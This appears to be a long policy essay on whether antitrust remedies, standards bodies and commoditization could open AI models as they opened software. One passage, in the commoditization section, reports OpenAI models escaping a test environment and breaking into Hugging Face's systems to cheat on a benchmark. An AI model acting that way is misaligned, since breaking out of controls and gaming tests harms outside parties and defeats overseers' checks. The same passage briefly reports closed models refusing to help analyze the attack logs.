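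Google can no longer make exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, Search, Chrome or Google Assistant, according to the Department of Justice. It can't require a phone company to install Gemini as a condition of getting another Google app, and it can't pay for a default position for more than a year at a time. The law firm Winston & Strawn (2025) points out that the judgment also covers Gemini's successors.

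Google must also share some data with "qualified competitors", which have to show each year that they still plan to compete. Mehta said OpenAI, like Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, should have no difficulty qualifying. FindLaw explains that qualified competitors can get a one-time copy of certain data from Google's index, such as a list of the web pages Google has visited and their spam scores. They can also get some data on how people use the search results, and Google must sell them search results while they build their own services.

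The judgment does not require Google to open Gemini's weights or code. It applies to AI products only if one of their main functions is "answering information-seeking prompts across a wide variety of topics". The government proposed a definition covering anything that used generative AI, but Mehta rejected it because it would have included features unrelated to search in products such as Google Photos.

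Mehta also refused to make Google sell Chrome or stop paying for default positions. Both sides have appealed. Enforcers want the appeals court to end Google's revenue sharing with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to overturn the whole verdict. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026. They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the existing order.

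### Europe and Britain

The European Commission has gone further than the American court in opening interfaces. In July 2026 it announced two sets of binding measures for Google, in *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). The Commission relied on the Digital Markets Act, whose duties apply at all times, so it didn't have to prove a past offence.

The first set covers Android phones, which about 60 percent of mobile users in the EU have. Google must give competing AI assistants free access to 11 features that Gemini uses, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. For example, a user will be able to wake another company's assistant by voice and have it order food through a delivery app. Google must also give competing assistants equal access to Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the phone. They can send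 it requests, but Google doesn't have to give them a copy of the weights to change or use elsewhere. Google must have most of these measures in place by August 2027.

The second set covers search data, which Google must start sharing in January 2027. In a companion document, also called *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the Commission says Google's earlier offer removed between 90 and 100 percent of unique queries and excluded chatbots. Companies whose chatbots search the web can now apply for the data, and the price must be based on Google's cost of sharing it. But they can use the data only to improve search, not to train general-purpose AI models, so the measures help them improve their chatbots' search tools but not the underlying models.

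The Commission has also used ordinary competition law against Meta. Meta had changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses, which shut out other companies' chatbots, and then offered to readmit them for a fee. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while it investigates, as Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. The order can last until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10 percent of its annual revenue for not complying. The full decision restores the earlier terms, including free service messages, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

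Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get a paid product for free. It has a point about who benefits, since some of the companies best placed to use access to WhatsApp or Android sell closed models. Opening these platforms still gives users more choice of assistant, and a small company could use the access to offer one built on open weights.

The Commission acted much faster against Meta than it had against Microsoft. It began looking at the new terms in 2025 and issued the order the following June. Chan notes that the Commission has turned to temporary orders after criticism that its earlier technology cases took too long.

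Britain has done less. The CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, and decided in 2024 and 2025 that it could not investigate any of them as mergers. In October 2025 it gave Google's search business a special status that lets the CMA impose rules on it. That status covered the AI answers in search results but not the Gemini assistant.

### Which company, and which remedy?

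A case about models themselves would need a dominant company, and so far no AI developer is clearly dominant. A regulator might define a narrower market, such as consumer chatbots, but would still have to show that one company has lasting power there and has abused it. Keeping weights secret is not by itself an abuse. These requirements help explain why authorities have started with Google and Meta, which already control search engines, phones and messaging. France has also been investigating Nvidia.

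Brookings wants governments to act before any company becomes dominant, and names data, computing power and models as the three bottlenecks. It argues that closed-model companies control what other developers can build through their interfaces, and says hundreds of applications faced costly changes when OpenAI altered access to GPT-3.5. Those costs are real, but an order to open the request format, similar to the Samba agreement, would achieve little because competitors already copy the format freely. Samba's developers lacked a description of the interface, whereas developers of open models mostly lack the money and computing power to train a better model.

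Antitrust orders could also address contract terms. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit customers from using their models' output to develop competing models. Banning such clauses would help developers of open models use that output for training, and a company could comply without handing over any weights. But judges might hesitate, since the companies would object that competitors were free-riding on their investment.

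Compulsory licensing of weights would come closest to the 1956 patent remedy, but AT&T's patents were already public, so its licensees needed permission more than information. Licensing secret weights would also require disclosing them, and nobody can take them back once they are out. A court could limit that risk by licensing them only to approved hosting companies, which would increase price competition but would not make the model open.

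Weights also go out of date quickly, whereas many Bell patents were still useful years after the decree. The decree covered only patents that AT&T already had, and Watzinger and colleagues found signs that it delayed new patents in 1955 to get them past the cut-off date. With open-weight models only about four months behind closed ones, a court order covering existing closed weights could be worth little by the time appeals ended.

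An order that included future models would avoid this problem, but might discourage companies from training them. Bell Labs kept inventing after 1956, which is some evidence that it wouldn't. But AT&T was a regulated monopoly whose regulators let it earn a return on what it invested, and AI companies have no such guarantee.

The law also makes it hard to force AI companies to open their models. European courts make a dominant company license its property only in exceptional circumstances, chiefly when competitors can't do without it. That competitors need access to a closed model would be hard to argue while open models are nearly as good. American courts are even more reluctant to require licensing. Mehta's opinion quotes the Supreme Court's warning against a court imposing "a duty to deal that it cannot explain or adequately and reasonably supervise".

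The remedy that helped Unix most was the ban on AT&T entering other businesses. An equivalent today would let a company such as Google develop AI for its own use but forbid it to sell models. The company might then give its models away, as AT&T nearly did with Unix, or keep them to itself. The Justice Department came closest to separating Google from part of the AI business in November 2024, when it proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic. It dropped the proposal in March 2025. American agencies have failed in all three recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, though cases against Amazon and Apple have yet to go to trial.

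## Did standards bodies open software, and could they open AI models?

A standards body is a group in which companies, researchers and sometimes governments agree on a specification that competing products can follow. Standards bodies opened some software interfaces and took control of others away from a single owner. They rarely opened code, and they often approved what engineers had already built and users had already chosen. The SQL committee, for example, cut its draft down to match vendors' existing products.

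In AI, a new foundation oversees a widely used protocol for connecting models to other software. A company can support that protocol while keeping its models closed.

### Rival standards for Unix

Unix ran on many makes of computer, so in 1980 it was the obvious candidate for a common operating system. But each manufacturer that licensed AT&T's code added its own features, and more than 100 versions were in use by the mid-1980s, according to an estimate Kelty quotes. A program written for one version often needed changes to run on another.

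Customers began to ask for "open systems", mostly meaning products from different suppliers that worked together. Hardly anyone meant shared source code. At a 1990 conference, a speaker reportedly said that a technology is open if people who ask for access get a price list rather than a lawyer's letter. The marketing consultant Regis McKenna advised manufacturers to support new standards early so they could influence them, but warned that manufacturers "must keep something proprietary" or nobody would make any money.

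In 1984 a Unix users' group published a list of functions that every version should offer. Manufacturers ignored it, but the IEEE, a professional society of engineers, used it as the starting point for POSIX, a formal standard published in 1988. POSIX specified which operating system functions a program could call and what each should do. Each manufacturer could write its own code for those functions and keep it secret.

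AT&T published a competing definition of Unix based on its own version. Other manufacturers distrusted it because AT&T could change its code and the standard together, and would always know about changes first. A group of mostly European manufacturers formed X/Open to reconcile the two definitions. In October 1987, AT&T announced that it would buy 20 percent of Sun Microsystems and merge its version of Unix with Sun's. IBM, Digital Equipment, Hewlett-Packard and others responded in 1988 by founding the Open Software Foundation to produce a rival Unix. In October 1988, AT&T, Sun and 17 other companies set up Unix International to promote AT&T's version. About ten companies belonged to both groups.

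The rivalry left the manufacturers' code closed. Kelty writes that it ended with Microsoft's Windows as the winner because nobody resolved the conflict between companies wanting compatible products and wanting to own what made theirs different. But Windows had not yet won the server market in 2000, when customers were still spending twice as much on Unix servers as on Windows servers. Kelty also argues that compatible operating systems are impossible without shared source code. Linux is a counterexample, because Torvalds wrote a compatible system without any of AT&T's code.

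POSIX probably did more for outsiders like Torvalds than for the manufacturers' customers, although books and manuals already described Unix in detail.

### Why the official network protocols lost

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the telephone authorities' standards body developed OSI, the set of protocols that many governments expected to become universal. It was an official standard by 1985. The US government and General Motors adopted it, and textbooks described its success as inevitable. But few working versions existed, and by 1993 TCP/IP had overtaken it.

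Kelty traces the result partly to how people wrote the two sets of protocols. Government and company representatives at the OSI meetings tried to satisfy everyone and produced long, complicated documents, which ISO sold at high prices. A manufacturer had to write its own implementation, with few existing ones to copy or test against. Anyone on the network could get the TCP/IP specifications for free, and Berkeley's Unix included working source code. A programmer could test a new version by connecting it to the network. Companies later had another reason to choose TCP/IP, because the web ran on it.

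The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which formed in the mid-1980s, turned this way of working into a procedure. Anyone may join a working group, and people take part as individuals even when their employers pay for the trip. Someone posts a draft, the group argues about it by email and at meetings, and the writers revise it. The group's chair then decides, without a formal vote, whether the draft has "rough consensus", which means support from well over half of the active participants. Before publication, a steering group asks the whole IETF for objections. *A Tale of Two Layers* (Contreras, 2017) quotes "rough consensus and running code", the slogan that the internet engineer David Clark gave the IETF in 1992.

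The ARPANET had switched to TCP/IP before the IETF existed, so the IETF did not choose it. The government had also funded TCP/IP for years, so its victory over OSI doesn't by itself show which standards procedure was better. The IETF's main contribution was to keep the protocols free and open to outside engineers after companies became interested in them.

### What slows a committee down

The IETF became much slower at setting standards as the internet became commercial. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) tested whether companies' competing interests caused the slowdown. He collected 2,601 drafts that IETF working groups had received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. For each group, he calculated the share of email domains on its mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

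A busy group might be slow because its technology is difficult. To allow for this, Simcoe compared two kinds of document that the IETF publishes through the same procedure. Some are standards, which can make one company's technology the winner. The others only give information or describe experiments, so companies have little reason to fight over them. Standards took 774 days on average, and the other documents took 595.

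Each percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of about eight months. Other versions of the calculation gave between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, or roughly four months to a year in total. The delays were longest for applications and the protocols just beneath them, where companies were bringing out new products, and much shorter for the basic protocols that everyone already used.

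Any committee that hopes to standardize frontier AI faces this problem. Commercial interest in AI is intense. A typical internet standard took two years, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. A committee can work faster if it starts with something that competitors have already adopted, but then it has less influence over what they adopt.

### Patents and the price of a standard

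A published specification is not fully open if people must pay for a patent licence to use it, as Americans did with SSL. Biddle, White and Woods (2010), in *How Many Standards in a Laptop*, studied how common such terms were. They identified 251 standards that let a laptop's parts and programs work with other products, and estimated that the full number was closer to 500. Formal standards bodies had produced 90 of the 251, less formal groups of companies 112, and single companies 49.

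| Patent terms | Standards | Share of those with known terms |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable and non-discriminatory" | 148 | 75% |
| Royalty-free | 43 | 22% |
| Patent pool (one licence covers several owners' patents) | 6 | 3% |
| Unknown | 54 | |

"Reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms require a patent owner to license everyone but allow it to charge. Some owners charge nothing, so the table understates how many standards were free in practice. Even if all 54 standards with unknown terms were royalty-free, only 39 percent of the total would have been free by rule. Biddle, who was Intel's standards lawyer, and his co-authors left out dominant proprietary technologies, so the count doesn't cover everything on the laptop.

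Internet standards have unusually few patents declared against them. Contreras reports that companies had declared nearly 170,000 patents as relevant to the standards of ETSI, the European body behind much of mobile telephony, but only 667 to those of the IETF, which develops internet standards. Companies declare too many patents at ETSI, but he doubts that this explains such a large gap. He thinks much of it arose because national telephone monopolies and their suppliers shaped the mobile standards, while the early internet engineers worked mainly for universities and the government, which seldom patented anything. Contreras is a legal adviser to the IETF, but the gap is too large for bias to explain.

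Since 1996 the IETF has required participants to disclose their patents, but not to license them for free. Disclosure lets a working group choose another design if it dislikes the terms. In 59 percent of the disclosures between 2007 and 2010, the patent owner promised a free licence or something equivalent.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which Berners-Lee founded in 1994 partly because he found the IETF slow, went further. It started writing a patent policy in 1999, after several companies disclosed patents on technology in its draft standards. The first version of the policy would have let companies charge "reasonable" fees for the use of their patents. Most of the nearly 2,500 public comments opposed it, and many open-source developers accused large companies of trying to hijack the web. The W3C started again and adopted a royalty-free policy, which took effect in February 2004.

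Under this policy, an organization that joins a working group agrees to license its essential patents, meaning those that nobody could avoid infringing while following the standard, for free. A participant can exclude a patent within a time limit, which gives the group a chance to design around it (W3C, 2004). If W3C knows that an essential patent isn't available for free, it won't approve the standard except in rare cases that need almost unanimous support.

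W3C's patent policy can't bind outsiders. In 2003 a small firm, Eolas, won a $521 million verdict against Microsoft over Internet Explorer, based on a patent that allegedly covered a key part of HTML. W3C could only ask the patent office to re-examine the patent, which did not survive later challenges. But serious conflicts have been rare. In the policy's first ten years, W3C needed only 12 special groups to deal with patent problems, and according to Contreras, the groups resolved all the problems without much disruption.

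W3C's royalty-free patent policy is the best evidence that a standards body can affect openness, because its members could have chosen to allow fees and nearly did. But the web had already been open for more than ten years by then, and the policy kept it that way. IBM, SAP and Microsoft reportedly took some later proposals to bodies that allowed fees.

### The Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own can only produce output such as text. If someone asks an AI assistant to move a meeting, other software has to change the calendar. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way to connect the model to that software. The calendar company runs a small program, called a server, which lists the available actions and the information each one needs. The application that runs the assistant gives this list to the model. The model replies with an action and its details, such as the new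 time. The application sends these to the server and passes the result back to the model.

Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 assistants to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate pieces of software. With a shared protocol, it takes 110 implementations, because each assistant and each tool needs to support the protocol only once.

Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'*. In December 2025 it donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025), part of the Linux Foundation. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source agent. Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each paid $350,000 to become founding platinum members. The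 Stack reports that platinum membership buys "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects".

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 57 new members in August, including Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo, and had 305 members by late October.

MCP's code and specification were already open when Anthropic donated it, so the donation mainly changed its governance. Google did much the same with Kubernetes a year after releasing it. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that a neutral body should look after MCP and describes Anthropic as its only maintainer, a description that was already out of date when the paper appeared in June. MCP's governance is now open by the definition used here, because several independent companies share control, though the largest have paid for more influence than the rest.

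The protocol is still changing. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the 28 July 2026 version as a break with earlier ones, especially for large systems that spread their work over many servers. A similar foundation could take over the request formats that OpenAI and Anthropic control, so competitors would no longer have to follow one company's decisions.

Model weights are much harder for a standards body to open, because a company that shared them would be giving competitors the product it sells. Anthropic gains from sharing MCP because its models become more useful with every tool that supports the protocol, even if the tool's maker built it for a competitor's assistant. W3C's members made a similar trade when they gave up fees on a few essential patents and kept the rest of their patents and all their code. Membership in a standards body is voluntary, so one that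 demanded weights would probably lose the companies whose models it most wanted to open.

### Are replaceable parts enough?

O'Reilly thinks replaceable parts matter more than weights or licences. He points out that Unix attracted a lot of outside work despite its proprietary licence because it consisted of small tools that people could combine and replace. OpenOffice, a set of office programs, had an open licence but was one large, tightly connected piece of software and never attracted much of a community.

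O'Reilly sees MCP as a step in the right direction because it separates the model from the tools and data around it. Addy Osmani, a programmer who read a draft of O'Reilly's essay, told him that almost nobody he works with changes a model's weights, but that they constantly rewrite the instructions and software around the model.

Simcoe (2013) provides some support for O'Reilly. Using data from the IETF and W3C, he found that the internet's design is modular, or made of largely separate parts, and argued that this makes it easy to adapt to new uses. But nearly all the standards he studied were free to use as well as modular, so we can't tell from his data which mattered more.

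O'Reilly's argument works well for switching suppliers. Suppose a law firm uses MCP to connect its document archive to an AI assistant. It can later switch to a different model, including an open-weight one on its own machines, without rebuilding the connection. That makes it easier for open models to compete, much as Linux benefited from the programs people had already written for Unix.

The firm still can't find out why a closed model misreads a certain kind of contract, or correct the fault in the weights. It can adjust its instructions, wait for the next version or switch to another model, which may also be closed. Hatta treats how AI systems connect and how developers build them as separate problems that need different rules. An open protocol for connecting systems doesn't require anyone to reveal training data, code or weights.

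O'Reilly concedes part of this. He cites the developer Drew Breunig, who observed that each new version of the leading models moves more of the product's behaviour from instructions users can edit into the weights. If that continues, users will be able to replace the parts around the model but will have less and less control over what the model does.

MCP also helps builders of open models much less than POSIX helped developers of open operating systems. POSIX described what each function had to do, so a skilled programmer could write code that did it, but MCP doesn't cover how to train a model to choose the right tool.

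## Did commoditization open software, and could it open AI models?

Companies paid for some of the most important open software because they made their money from something else. IBM, for example, paid programmers to work on Linux and sold servers that ran it. Servers and operating systems are complements, meaning customers buy more of one when the other gets cheaper. Products are commoditized when they become interchangeable with their rivals and compete mainly on price. A company generally wants this to happen to its complements but not to its own product.

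Companies funded a lot of open software because they wanted to commoditize software, but they rarely opened their own leading products for that reason. Chip makers, cloud companies and others have a similar reason to support open AI models. So far, commoditization has made older AI capabilities very cheap, but it has not made the best models open or interchangeable.

### Why companies pay for free software

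Joel Spolsky, a programmer and software entrepreneur, argued in *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002) that "[s]mart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." The lowest price a complement can sustain is what he calls the commodity price, which arises when many competitors sell indistinguishable goods.

Suppose a company called Alder spends $2,000 to make each server, and another company sells the operating system the servers need for $2,000. Nobody will pay $10,000 for the two together, but each $1,000 off the combined price brings in 10,000 more buyers a year. Alder chooses the server price that maximizes its profit.

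| | Operating system costs $2,000 | Operating system is free |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's best server price | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| Total cost to the buyer | $7,000 | $6,000 |
| Servers Alder sells each year | 30,000 | 40,000 |
| Alder's yearly profit | $90 million | $160 million |

Alder earns $70 million more a year when the operating system is free, so it could spend anything less than that on a free one each year and still profit. Buyers also pay less, but the operating system company loses $60 million in sales.

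If other companies also made servers, they would benefit from the free system without having paid for it. Alder might still pay if its own gain were large enough, and it would be better off if the others contributed too. Competing companies came to employ people to work on Linux for roughly this reason.

The complement can also be hardware. *Laws of Tech* describes how personal computers became a commodity with very thin profit margins, and how their low prices increased demand for MS-DOS. Microsoft benefited while keeping its own code closed.

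### IBM's billion dollars

In December 2000, IBM's chief executive, Louis Gerstner, said the company would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. Wilcox (2000), in *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001*, reported that about 1,500 IBM developers were already working on it. IBM planned to support Linux on all its hardware, in its consulting business and in its middleware, the software that runs between an operating system and a company's applications. Gerstner predicted that three of IBM's competitors, Sun, Microsoft and the storage company EMC, were making "the last big proprietary play" the industry would see for a long time.

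IBM spent much of the billion on things other than Linux itself. According to Computerworld, it covered every IBM division's Linux budget, including training, salaries, marketing and support for open-source projects. IBM had no interest in publishing its own version of Linux. It also spent some of the money adapting its own software to run on Linux and buying full-page newspaper advertisements, according to LinuxDevices' *IBM* (2002).

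The head of IBM's server group said in January 2002 that the company had already recovered almost all of the money through sales of software and systems. IBM then reported more than $1 billion in Linux-related revenue for 2002 (Galli, 2003, *Linux Brings In $1 Billion in Revenue for IBM*). The research firm Gartner estimated that revenue at about $1.2 billion, according to LWN's *CIO Update* (2003). These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they count revenue, not profit, and some customers would have bought IBM machines with another operating system.

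IBM's support probably mattered most to cautious companies. A Gartner analyst told Wilcox that nobody was making major commitments to Linux for commercial applications yet. But Linux was already the second most shipped server operating system by then, so IBM helped it spread but did not create its success. IBM also kept its mainframe operating system and DB2 database closed.

### Asay and Kamp

Matt Asay, who writes about open source for InfoWorld, thinks open source wins when everyone needs a technology and "no one wants to compete on" it. In the column that Briefly excerpts, he argues that Google, Facebook and Amazon shared the cost of maintaining Linux so they could compete on search, social networks and cloud services.

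This is right about Google and Amazon but too broad about everyone else. Sun and Microsoft were still competing hard on operating systems in 2000. Linux needed only a large enough group of companies that didn't want to compete on operating systems, and most of those companies used operating systems or sold something else. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete on the quality of their models, so by Asay's rule, frontier models are among the last products we should expect to be open. He expects companies to make money from closed products built on open models, such as specialized agents and exclusive datasets.

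Poul-Henning Kamp, a longtime developer of the Berkeley Unix descendant FreeBSD, attributes the success of free Unix systems to the failings of the companies that sold Unix. In *Free and Open Source Software–and Other Market Failures*, published in Communications of the ACM, he recalls that their machines in the late 1980s were overpriced, unreliable and deliberately incompatible. In 1988 his employer bought a very large Unix computer, and the supplier then refused to support it if anyone compiled programs in C, the language Unix itself was written in. Kamp guarantees that almost nobody would run Linux or FreeBSD today if people could have bought a solid, reasonably priced Unix for their PCs, with "no strings attached".

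Nobody can test that guarantee. BSDi did sell a Unix system for $995 in the early 1990s, but AT&T's subsidiary sued it, so the offer came with a legal complication. Kamp's account does explain why frustrated programmers started Linux, which the complement argument leaves out. Torvalds began the project in 1991 without a corporate sponsor. Companies with something else to sell later helped expand it, and IBM's billion came ten years after the project began.

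Closed AI companies leave gaps of this kind too. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reports that closed models refused on security grounds to help Hugging Face analyze the attack logs, so the company used open models on its own machines.

### A model of Linux against Windows

*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2003) presents a mathematical model in which a free product that keeps improving usually fails to beat an expensive one, even in the long run.

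In each period a new group of customers arrives, and each customer chooses Windows or Linux. Linux is always free. Microsoft sets the price of Windows to maximize its profits over the long run, and an extra copy costs it nothing. Both systems become more valuable as people use them, because users report faults and other companies write programs for popular systems. Windows' lead, y, depends on how many people have ever chosen each system:

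y = (Windows users) − s × (Linux users)

The number s measures how much each Linux user adds compared with each Windows user. It is above 1 if Linux users add more, for example because they can fix the code themselves. The lead determines β(y), the most any customer would pay to have Windows instead of Linux. If Microsoft charges p, its share of new customers is 1 − p/β(y).

The outcome depends on how far ahead Microsoft looks. Suppose s is 1.8. To earn the most in the current period, Microsoft would charge half of β and win half of the new customers. Its lead would then change by 0.5 − (1.8 × 0.5) = −0.4 every period, and Linux would eventually become the better product. If Microsoft instead charges about 36 percent of β, it wins 64 percent of new customers, and its lead stays constant because 1.8 × 0.36 is about 0.64.

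The size of the lead that Microsoft chooses to maintain satisfies the main equation:

β′(y)/β(y) = r(s − 1)/s

The left side is the proportional increase in β from a slightly larger lead, and r is the rate at which Microsoft discounts future profits. A more patient company has a lower r and maintains a larger lead. In one of the paper's examples, r is 5 percent, s is 1.8, and Linux could eventually become 50 percent more valuable than Windows ever could. Windows still survives indefinitely if customers prefer it at the start.

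If s is 1 or less, Windows drives Linux out completely. Linux can displace Windows in three situations:

- Each copy of Windows costs Microsoft something to sell or support, and s is large enough.
- Enough customers who would have bought Windows have committed themselves to Linux. Governments might do this, or companies such as IBM that want to weaken Microsoft.
- Microsoft cares only about current profits.

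Microsoft did use price in this way. In a leaked 2002 email, its head of sales told managers they could draw on a special fund to offer steep discounts, or even free software, to governments and large institutions that might choose Linux. The model also implies that piracy helps Windows, since some people who copy it illegally would otherwise use Linux. Across 51 countries, Linux was indeed used less where piracy was more common. But piracy was also more common in poorer countries, so income could explain the pattern.

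The model fits desktop computers well, because Windows stayed ahead there. It fits internet servers less well, because Linux took over there, though the second exception could explain this if large buyers such as Google count as committed. The model also leaves out Unix, and Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat note that in early 2003 Sun's Unix customers seemed to be switching to Linux fastest.

For AI, the value of s is probably low. Outsiders rarely improve an open model's weights, while a company that hosts a closed model can learn from how customers use it. By the economic model's logic, open AI models should disappear. They haven't, because companies keep paying to train new ones, an investment the economic model doesn't include. Many customers also switch AI models from one month to the next, so a leader's past users give it less protection than Windows had. The result that carries over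 best is that a patient leader can hold off a free competitor by cutting prices early.

### Copying the IBM PC and Java

Competitors can also turn a product into a commodity by copying it. IBM built its 1981 personal computer mostly from parts that anyone could buy. The main exception was the BIOS, a small built-in program that let the operating system use the keyboard, screen and disks. IBM printed the code in a manual but held the copyright, so a competitor that copied the code risked a lawsuit.

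Compaq got around this with clean-room design. One group of engineers studied IBM's BIOS and described exactly what it did. A second group, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from the description. Compaq began selling its compatible computer in 1983, and in 1984 Phoenix started selling a compatible BIOS to any manufacturer. IBM soon had many competitors whose machines ran the same programs.

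Clones opened the IBM PC market to other manufacturers, but Compaq and Phoenix kept the code for their own versions of the BIOS closed. Microsoft probably gained the most, because it could sell MS-DOS to all the manufacturers.

Google did something similar with Java. For Android, it copied about 11,500 lines that declare the names and formats of Java's commands, and wrote its own code to carry most of them out. Oracle, which had bought Java's owner, sued in 2010. In April 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to two that the copying was fair use, a defence to copyright infringement. This was partly because Google took only what programmers needed to apply their existing skills to a new system. The ruling makes it safer to copy an interface in similar circumstances, but it doesn't oblige anyone to reveal code. It also came roughly ten years after Android became the leading phone system.

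### Who wants cheap AI models?

Most of the first 25 signatories in Nvidia's copy of the July 2026 letter on open weights sell products or services that would be easier to sell if models were cheap. The grouping below is based on each organization's main activity.

| Main activity | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, computers, cloud and IT services | 4 | Dell, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia |
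| Advertising | 1 | Meta |
| Software and online services that can use AI models | 7 | Box, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Perplexity, Replit, ServiceNow, Telnyx |
| Developing models, many of them open | 4 | Arcee AI, Black Forest Labs, Mistral, Reflection |
| Hosting or comparing models | 2 | Arena, Hugging Face |
| Investing, and lobbying for start-ups | 4 | American Innovators Network, Andreessen Horowitz, Emergence Capital, Y Combinator |
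| Nonprofit work on open software | 2 | Linux Foundation, Mozilla |
| Mining | 1 | Mariana Minerals |

The complement argument applies to the 12 organizations in the first three rows. Models are a complement to Nvidia's chips and a cost to Box. The investors own shares in many companies that buy AI. According to an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator led the creation of the American Innovators Network, another signatory, so they in effect signed twice.

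The commoditization argument applies poorly to the four model developers, because cheap models lower the price of their own product. A small company that can't outspend OpenAI can release free weights to attract users, then sell them hosting or customization.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the 25 sells access to a closed frontier model. The companies best known for developing such models were not among the 25, but Microsoft was, and it sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud. Google and OpenAI signed later. Signing requires little, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to releasing a model. Nvidia supports open models but keeps most of CUDA closed.

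Releasing a strong model is a better test of a company's motives, and Meta has changed its position twice. In 2024 Zuckerberg said that giving away Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" because Meta didn't depend on selling access to models. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, citing the risks of far more capable AI (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta had just paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and reorganized its AI labs. Its next major model, Muse Spark, was closed, which worried developers who had built products on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*.

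Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model under a standard open-source licence. Zuckerberg told Axios he worried more about centralized control of AI than about the specific risks other people discuss. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* suggests Meta had a commercial reason, because running AI had become expensive and businesses wanted more control over their models.

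Meta earned most of its money from advertising throughout this period, so the complement argument explains why it could afford to release models but not why it stopped and started again. Its position among competitors probably mattered too. A company that is behind has less to lose by giving a model away than one that has a leading model and is trying to match OpenAI.

Chinese labs have similar reasons for opening their models. Alibaba rents out computing power, so free Qwen models can bring customers to its cloud, though it has kept some of its strongest models closed. Open weights also let foreign companies use a Chinese model without sending their data to China. China's shortage of advanced chips may be another reason, since a lab that lacks the computing power to serve users worldwide can still reach those who run the model on their own machines. One of Huawei's AI data centers has about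 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that keeping technology closed gives only a temporary advantage and that openness helps attract talented people.

These motives could change. If a Chinese lab took a clear lead and could serve customers abroad, it would have more reason to charge for access.

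### Distillation and cloning

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer without the teacher's weights can send it many questions and train the student to give similar answers. The teacher's owner can also train the student on the probabilities the teacher calculates for every possible next word, such as 50 percent for "grey", 30 percent for "blue" and 20 percent for "dark". Outsiders often see only the word the teacher outputs.

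Meta used distillation to train Muse Glimmer. According to Verdict, the first phase of training used Muse Spark's probabilities. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), and is small enough to run on a good personal computer. Distillation therefore lets a company give away a smaller model that learned from its best one while keeping the best one closed.

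Using a competitor's model as the teacher is more like cloning the BIOS. In both cases the developer studies what a product does and builds a substitute without copying its code or weights. But Compaq's engineers could list everything the BIOS had to do and check whether programs ran, while nobody can write such a list for a language model. The student therefore only approximates its teacher and may do much worse on questions unlike those in its training. The student also needs a lot of computing power of its own.

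Cloners could also overtake the original more easily than distilled models can. Compaq sold a PC with Intel's 386 processor in 1986, months before IBM did, because it could buy the same chip. Distillation can help open models stay close behind closed ones, but a student model can surpass its teacher only if the developer adds other training, and much of the difficulty and cost lies in that training.

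The legal questions also differ, because *Google v. Oracle* concerned copyright in an interface. Disputes over distillation are mostly about the closed labs' contract terms prohibiting it, and whether someone used false accounts to collect outputs. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused Chinese developers of stealing from American models. He threatened sanctions and a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

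OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). The National CIO Review's *Meta Expands Its Open-Weight AI Push* reports that Zuckerberg wants changes to American policy on distillation because he thinks restrictions could disadvantage American developers. The July letter defends distillation but calls "unlawful efforts to extract value" from closed models a legitimate concern, without specifying how to distinguish the two.

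### Do falling prices make the frontier a commodity?

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Epoch AI measured this by finding the cheapest way to reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games at different times over three years, as summarized in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

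Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level:

| Time since a model first reached the level | Price fall per quarter | Price fall per year |
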